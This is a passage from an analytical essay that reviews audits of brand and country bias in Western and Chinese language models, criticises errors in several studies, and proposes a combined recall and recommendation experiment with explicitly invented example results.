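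Their scoring of such answers is also unclear. They define a mention as any response that names the brand. They quote GPT-4o as responding, "I don't have information about Zhizibianjie in my knowledge base." That response names the brand, yet they report a mention rate of zero for Western models. Either the coders didn't follow the definition or the quotation comes from outside the data. They haven't released the answers, so nobody else can recode them.

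Huang and colleagues began with 2,800 pairs and removed 891 whose questions contained Chinese characters, mostly ones about Chinese brands. This kept the language constant but removed the questions that used those brands' Chinese names. They list Moutai, a liquor, as one of the affected brands, although the 30 brands are supposed to be office software.

The deletions are also hard to reconcile with the results. The overall mention rates are exactly the averages of the rates for the three groups of brands, which suggests that the groups were equal in size, at about 636 pairs each. The authors say each brand was equally represented. But if the groups had been equal before the deletions, at about 933 pairs each, removing mostly Chinese-brand questions would have left fewer than 490 pairs for the Chinese brands.

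Assuming the groups are equal in size leads to another contradiction. Each group would have about 318 answers from the Chinese models. At a mention rate of 96.8%, about 10 of those answers would lack a mention across all ten Chinese brands, but Zhizibianjie alone accounts for 11. A slightly larger group would remove this small mismatch, but the Chinese models would still have had to mention the other nine brands in practically every answer, including answers to questions that didn't name them.

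The chi-square statistic for the case study is also wrong. For 0 of 32 against 21 of 32, the standard statistic is about 31, not 21.33. The correct value makes the difference more significant, but the error is another sign that the numbers need checking.

Western models may rarely suggest little-known Chinese software. This need not reflect a bias against China in particular, since ChatGPT also did not recommend German, Norwegian, Turkish and Estonian project management tools in Żatuchin's test. But the 56.4-point result shouldn't count as a measurement until someone repeats the experiment with questions that name no brand and publishes the answers.

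### Swapping the names of companies

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used a more controlled method. Its test sentences contain the information needed to classify them, and only the name changes between versions. In one sentence, X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria, so if a model's prediction changes with the name, the name must be the cause.

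They did this with 1,200 companies as well as with countries and politicians, using 16 downloadable models that included several versions of Qwen. For companies, the models judged sentiment, financial risk, violations of regulations and the quality of products or services. The researchers turned each prediction into a number, with higher values for more favourable labels, and compared it with the predictions for all the other companies in the same sentence:

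score = (prediction for this company − average for all companies) / standard deviation

They then averaged over about a thousand sentences per task. Western companies scored 0.045 on average and companies from the Global South −0.023. The difference is 0.068 standard deviations, so changing the name usually shifted a prediction very little. Measured against the spread of companies' average scores, the difference is larger, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Google, Microsoft and Coca-Cola had the highest scores, but Toyota was also in the top five.

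The preference for Western companies persisted when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian. The paper concludes that switching language "does not mitigate Western-aligned preferences", but switching to Chinese did make them weaker. Across companies, countries and politicians, the average deviation from zero was 0.203 in English and 0.085 in Chinese.

They also say that Chinese entities scored lower in Chinese than in English, which would be the opposite of a home-language advantage. But they list the two averages, 0.021 and −0.054, in an order that implies the reverse, so the result needs clarifying.

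This is good evidence that a company's name can affect a model's judgement even when the name is irrelevant. It is weaker evidence on the claim about Chinese models, because the main company results combine models from the United States, China, Canada and France. Elbouanani and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to open-ended text. A model that rates Google slightly more favourably in a risk assessment won't necessarily recommend it more often.

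### Other audits with Chinese models

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), which asked models how to invest money, gives a more direct example of a Chinese model recommending an American company. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its total stock investment into Apple. The choice isn't absurd, since Apple is one of the world's largest companies, but it is hard to explain by a simple preference for domestic companies.

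Western models don't always favour firms from their own region in finance either. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites a finding by Cao et al. (2025) that models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, and attributes the optimism to uneven training data. One possible explanation is that the models had seen less bad news about these firms.

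A brand's familiarity may matter more than its origin. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three Western models chose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones, whose product descriptions differed only in the name. They always recommended the real brand, in both English and Chinese. Western models might also pass over a real Chinese brand they have barely encountered, though an invented name is an extreme case of unfamiliarity.

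Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a similar effect in a test that included DeepSeek-V3.2. They asked four models to rank five real product pages from the Italian market. When they replaced the brand on one page with an invented name and kept the facts the same, that page ranked lower. Rewriting the page in a more persuasive style, without adding facts, made almost no difference.

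A separate part of the study used 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity. The models favoured brands that many Italians search for on Google, and turning on web search didn't reduce this preference. It weakened when the question began with a few sentences about the buyer's life, experience and budget. These results don't compare home regions, but they show that audits need popularity matching as much as recall tests do.

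*Your LLM Has a Passport* (2026), by Betello, Missault and others, provides the clearest recent support for a home preference. As Monaco and colleagues summarise it, downloadable models from the United States, Europe and China all leaned towards domestic brands when ranking shopping items, and stating the user's location could shift the rankings. DeepSeek favoured American names over Asian ones in ChoiceEval, but the two results may be compatible. ChoiceEval's "Asia" category is too broad to reveal a preference for Chinese brands, and the tasks also differ. A Chinese model could rank Chinese products above American ones when given both, yet still name mostly American brands when it has to produce the list itself.

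## Judging whether a recall score predicts recommendations

Recall tests are easier to run and grade than recommendation audits because they have an answer key. But there are several reasons to doubt that a model's score on questions about Chinese firms predicts how readily it recommends those firms, and each reason has a reasonable reply.

### From a need to a name

A recall question usually gives a name and asks for a fact, such as who founded the carmaker BYD. A request for a recommendation gives a need, such as a cheap electric car for a family, and the model has to produce the name "BYD" itself. A model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

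Testers can partly fix this by reversing the question and asking which company makes the Seal electric car. But that question has only one right answer, while dozens of cars would suit the family asking for a recommendation.

Recommending brands also involves ranking them, so a model may be able to recall ten suitable brands but name only three. Rienecker and colleagues kept the top five recommendations from each answer, because research on shoppers suggests that people rarely weigh up more than three to five options. They counted a brand in sixth place as absent, however much the model could recall about it. Models also differ in how often they make direct recommendations. GPT-4o did so 97.5% of the time and Gemini 73%.

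Knowledge about a brand probably affects how a model ranks it, since a model trained on more text about the brand has more material with which to recommend it. But a model can have the right information and still choose badly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which irrelevant cues changed which investments models recommended, even though the same models' probability estimates stayed close to the correct values.

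### Market share, place and language

A mostly American list of recommendations may simply reflect the market. DeepSeek-V3's log odds ratio of 4.02 for American against European laptops may therefore be weak evidence of its preferences. Rienecker and colleagues accept that market dominance probably explains part of the American lead over Europe in laptops, dating platforms and social media.

But auditors can allow for market share, and it doesn't fully explain the models' recommendations. All three models in that audit favoured American universities far more than the QS ranking would justify.

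A good recommendation depends on where the user lives, but the answer to a factual question, such as who founded BYD, does not. Language also matters for recommendations, as Żatuchin's test of accounting software showed, and for opinions. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), which examines models' positions on disputes between the United States and China, the language of the prompt accounted for 11.6% of the variation in scores, almost as much as the model's country of origin (12.0%).

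But recall also varies with language. If a tester ran both tests in Chinese and then both in English, the recall and recommendation results might rise and fall together.

### What web search adds

Many chatbots search the web before recommending anything, and the pages they find may then affect the recommendation more than what the model learned in training. However, the model often writes the search query and always selects which results to use, and its training could influence both steps.

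*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) studied how models choose between sources that disagree. The researchers put two conflicting statements into a collection of news articles. In one example, an English article named John Delcroft as a band's original singer and a Chinese article named John Ashwren. The band and both singers were invented, so no model could answer from memory. They asked 12 models for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. A model that answered "Ashwren" the first time and "Delcroft" the second had followed the Chinese text both times.

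The models almost never pointed out the conflict. Given about 25,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave just one of the two names in 2,385 of 2,400 queries. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged comment, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers ran the models at the lowest thinking setting, so models that think for longer might do better.

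Chinese and Western models had similar language preferences. Both tended to ignore Russian text. In the longest collections, both favoured Chinese text, the Chinese models more strongly. Models also tended to follow text in the language of the question.

Östling and Kurfalı write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they seem to have divided by the wrong total. They count 1,200 comparisons for each pair of languages, which is the total for all ten pairs. Each pair had 120 comparisons, from four kinds of question, six combinations of names and five prompt languages. For English against Russian, GPT-5 mini's choice followed the language in 97 of the 120, or 81%, the highest figure in the main results. Language can therefore matter far more than the paper suggests.

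If a search returns English and Chinese pages that disagree about a brand, the language of the question may therefore affect which pages the model uses. The experiment didn't test recommendations or which pages a search engine would return.

### Brands a model has never encountered

The main objection to all these doubts is that a model without search can't recommend a brand it has never learned about. If a noodle chain in Chengdu is missing from the training text, the model won't include it in a list of good ones, except by coincidence.

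A recall score must help predict whether a model will recommend an obscure brand, but it is little help with famous ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained on plenty of text about Tsinghua University in Beijing, and recalling the year it was founded is unlikely to make either model recommend it more. Recall may be more of a minimum requirement for a model to name a brand at all. Even then, a recall test can set the requirement too high, since a model could recommend BYD without being able to name its founder.

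### DeepSeek-V3's recall and its recommendations

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o have both been evaluated on Chinese SimpleQA, a Chinese recall test, and ChoiceEval, a recommendation audit by Rienecker and colleagues, though the test and the audit covered different things. The table shows both models' Chinese SimpleQA scores beside their ChoiceEval results for universities.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
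| Chinese SimpleQA, correct | 64.8% | 59.3% |
| US against Asian universities, log odds ratio | 4.94 | 4.96 |
| US against European universities, log odds ratio | 2.58 | 2.15 |
| US against all other universities, log odds ratio | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| Answers that recommended Stanford | 48.3% | 64.4% |

(The text of the audit gives DeepSeek's figure for Asia as 4.96, but its table of results has 4.94.)

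DeepSeek did better than GPT-4o on the Chinese recall test but favoured American universities about as strongly. It recommended Stanford less often, but mostly recommended other American universities instead.

This is a weak counterexample to the idea that a higher score on a Chinese test leads to more recommendations of Asian institutions. The recall test was in Chinese and covered all kinds of subjects, while the audit was in English and treated Asia as a single region. The two scores near 5 also depend heavily on how the audit handled rarely mentioned names, as explained earlier.

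### Results by question type

Huang and colleagues also split their mention rates for office software by type of question:

| Mention rate (%) | Western models | Chinese models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational ("What is X?") | 73.1 | 85.6 | 12.5 |
| Comparative | 68.7 | 87.2 | 18.5 |
| Recommendation | 51.3 | 90.4 | 39.1 |
| "Best tools" | 45.2 | 92.1 | 46.9 |

Taken at face value, the difference between the two groups of models is almost four times as large for "best tools" questions as for informational ones, so a test of knowledge would badly understate the difference in recommendations.

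The informational questions don't test knowledge, however, because they already contain the brand's name.

The figures for "best tools" questions, which name no brand, are also hard to believe. For the average brand to appear in 92.1% of answers, a typical answer would have to list about 28 of the study's 30 brands. The Chinese models also supposedly mentioned brands more often when the question didn't name them than when it did. Given these problems and those described earlier, the table has almost no value as evidence.

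Navigli and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Their 2023 survey cites research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language program. That research found that bias measured in embeddings didn't reliably match bias in later tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Navigli and colleagues see "little reason to believe" that language models will be any better. This was an expectation about social bias, so it applies to recall only by analogy, but it supports measuring recommendations directly instead of inferring them from another test.

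### Forecasts for Chinese firms

Knowing less about a firm could also make a model rate it too highly. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found that American models are more optimistic than Chinese models about Chinese firms. (This Cao is Sean Cao, who did not work on the 2023 study of ChatGPT's values.) They gave ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 the names of 4,978 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model predicted the firm's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after its training data ended, and wrote a short description of the business.

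ChatGPT's price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price, and its descriptions were more positive. Its forecasts were also less accurate, with price errors 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's. The table shows how much higher ChatGPT's forecasts were under different conditions:

| ChatGPT minus DeepSeek (yuan) | Share price | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, in English | 2.42 | 0.40 |
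| Asked in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Web search on | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Chinese news supplied to both models | −0.80 | 0.02 |

The differences in the bottom row are not statistically significant. When Cao and colleagues pasted summaries of two years of Chinese news about each firm into the prompt, ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. Web search narrowed the gap in price forecasts by 78%. The two models didn't differ significantly on 5,844 American firms.

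This is good evidence that missing information caused much of the difference. Over those two years, the average firm appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese news database and fewer than two in the American one. The Chinese coverage was also more negative, so ChatGPT probably lacked a lot of the bad news.

Less information didn't always mean more optimism, though. The researchers estimate from their model that ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for firms whose negative news appeared almost only in Chinese media, but about 0.7 yuan lower for firms whose positive news appeared almost only there. A low recall score for a firm therefore wouldn't show whether a model was likely to overrate or underrate it.

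Supplying the Chinese news in the prompt removed the whole gap, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training text rather than weakly stored. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that has stored a fact but can't recall it may also use the fact fully once it appears in the prompt.

Zhang (2026), in a discussion also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, raises other problems. The study used one forecast date and one developer from each country, so it can't show that American models in general are more optimistic. The forecasts were also poor. Zhang calculates that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 yuan, about 46% of the average actual price. Both models also produced forecasts for 100 invented firms with Chinese-sounding names, which suggests they can make up a plausible figure without any information about the firm. The two models' forecasts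 for these firms did not differ significantly, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a real difference.

The published errors for earnings look wrong. They imply that DeepSeek missed by about 2.7 yuan per share on average, although its forecasts averaged about 0.8 yuan and actual earnings about 0.6. Only extreme outliers or a different unit could produce an error that large, so the share-price result is safer to rely on.

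The study is limited as evidence on recommendations because it used news coverage as a proxy for what the models knew and named the firm in every prompt. A model might be too optimistic about a little-known Chinese firm when asked about it, yet never suggest that firm to an investor.

### Liking and knowing

Two models can recognise a name equally well and still rate it differently. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, the March 2025 audit in which DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than Western models did, included three invented leaders and tested whether the models recognised them. GPT-4o correctly treated the invented leaders as unreal 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek 100%, so neither was rating any name it saw. Both certainly have plenty of information about Xi, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for their different ratings.

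The country ratings support the same conclusion. DeepSeek rated China and Russia higher than the Western models did, but like them it placed both at the bottom of a list that also included the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United Nations. Taiwan and Japan ranked highest. A Chinese model can evidently have a lot of information about China without rating it highly. However, the audit didn't measure how much each model knew, so it can't show how closely a model's knowledge of a country is related to its rating.

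A model's values don't closely match its country of origin either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires about morals and values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese changed this only slightly.

How favourably a model views a subject can also affect its answers to factual questions. In another part of the 2025 audit, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements. The more favourable the assigned view, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. A recall test made of true-or-false statements could therefore partly measure whether a model favours the subject, so it is safer to ask for a name or a date.

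### A joint test of recall and recommendation

None of these studies tested the same models on both recall and recommendations for the same brands. An experiment that did could cover eight kinds of product, including laptops and electric cars, with five Chinese and five Western brands of each. All the brands should be on sale in the same country. Singapore would be a good choice because many people there use both English and Chinese.

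To test recall, the tester would ask about several stable facts for each brand. Half of the questions would give the fact and ask for the brand's name. To test recommendations, the tester would state the country and a need without naming any brand. The tester would run both tests many times in both languages.

In the following invented results, the recall scores and the Chinese model's mention rates stay the same, while the Western model's mention rates have two possible versions:

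| Brands (all figures in %) | Recall, Chinese model | Recall, Western model | Mentions, Chinese model | Mentions, Western model: version A | Mentions, Western model: version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Chinese brands that both models know well | 90 | 90 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| 20 Chinese brands that only the Chinese model knows well | 70 | 10 | 24 | 1 | 12 |
| All 40 Chinese brands | 80 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
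| 40 Western brands | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Across all brands, the difference of gaps is (80 − 80) − (50 − 80) = 30 points for recall. For mentions, it is (30 − 40) − (18 − 40) = 12 points in both versions. A tester who saw only these totals would probably conclude that recall predicts recommendations.

In version A, poor recall would explain why the Western model mentions Chinese brands less often than the Chinese model does. It mentions the Chinese brands it recalls about as often as the Chinese model does, and it almost never mentions the rest. In version B, it mentions both groups 12 points less often than the Chinese model does, so poor recall can't explain the gap.

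A regression can separate the two explanations using all the brands at once:

mention rate = brand + model + *b* × recall + *c* × home

"Brand" is a separate constant for each brand, and it accounts for whatever is the same for both models, including the brand's sales and fame in Singapore. "Model" is a separate constant for each model, and it accounts for the model's general tendency to name brands. "Home" is 1 if the model and the brand come from the same region and 0 otherwise.

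In version A, *b* is 0.37 and *c* is 0.5, so ten more points of recall go with 3.7 more points of mentions, and each model mentions its home brands only 0.5 points more often for other reasons. In version B, *b* is 0 and *c* is 6, so each model mentions its home brands 6 points more often for reasons unrelated to recall.

The little-known Chinese brands also need Western counterparts with similar sales and page views. Without them, a tester can't tell whether the Western model leaves out the Chinese brands because they are Chinese or because it leaves out obscure brands from any region.

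Sales figures can also show which model's mentions are further from actual market shares. In the table, Chinese brands make up 43% of the Chinese model's mentions (30 / 70) and 31% of the Western model's (18 / 58). If Chinese brands had 40% of sales, the Western model would be further from the market than the Chinese one.

The number of brands limits precision more than the number of questions does. Suppose the difference between the two models' mention rates has a standard deviation of 15 points across brands. The margin of error for a group of 20 brands is then 1.96 × 15 / √20 = 6.6 points, just small enough to distinguish version A's 1-point difference from version B's 12-point difference.

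The tester would then repeat the recommendation test with web search on. In version A, search should help the Western model find Chinese brands it doesn't know. If its mention rate for Chinese brands rose from 18% to 27% and nothing else changed, the difference of gaps would fall from 12 points to 3. In version B, search should reduce the difference less, because missing knowledge didn't cause it.

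If the difference stayed at 12 points in version A, the search engine might have failed to return pages about the Chinese brands. Giving both models the same pages about every brand, as Cao and colleagues did with news, would show whether the search engine or the model caused the difference.
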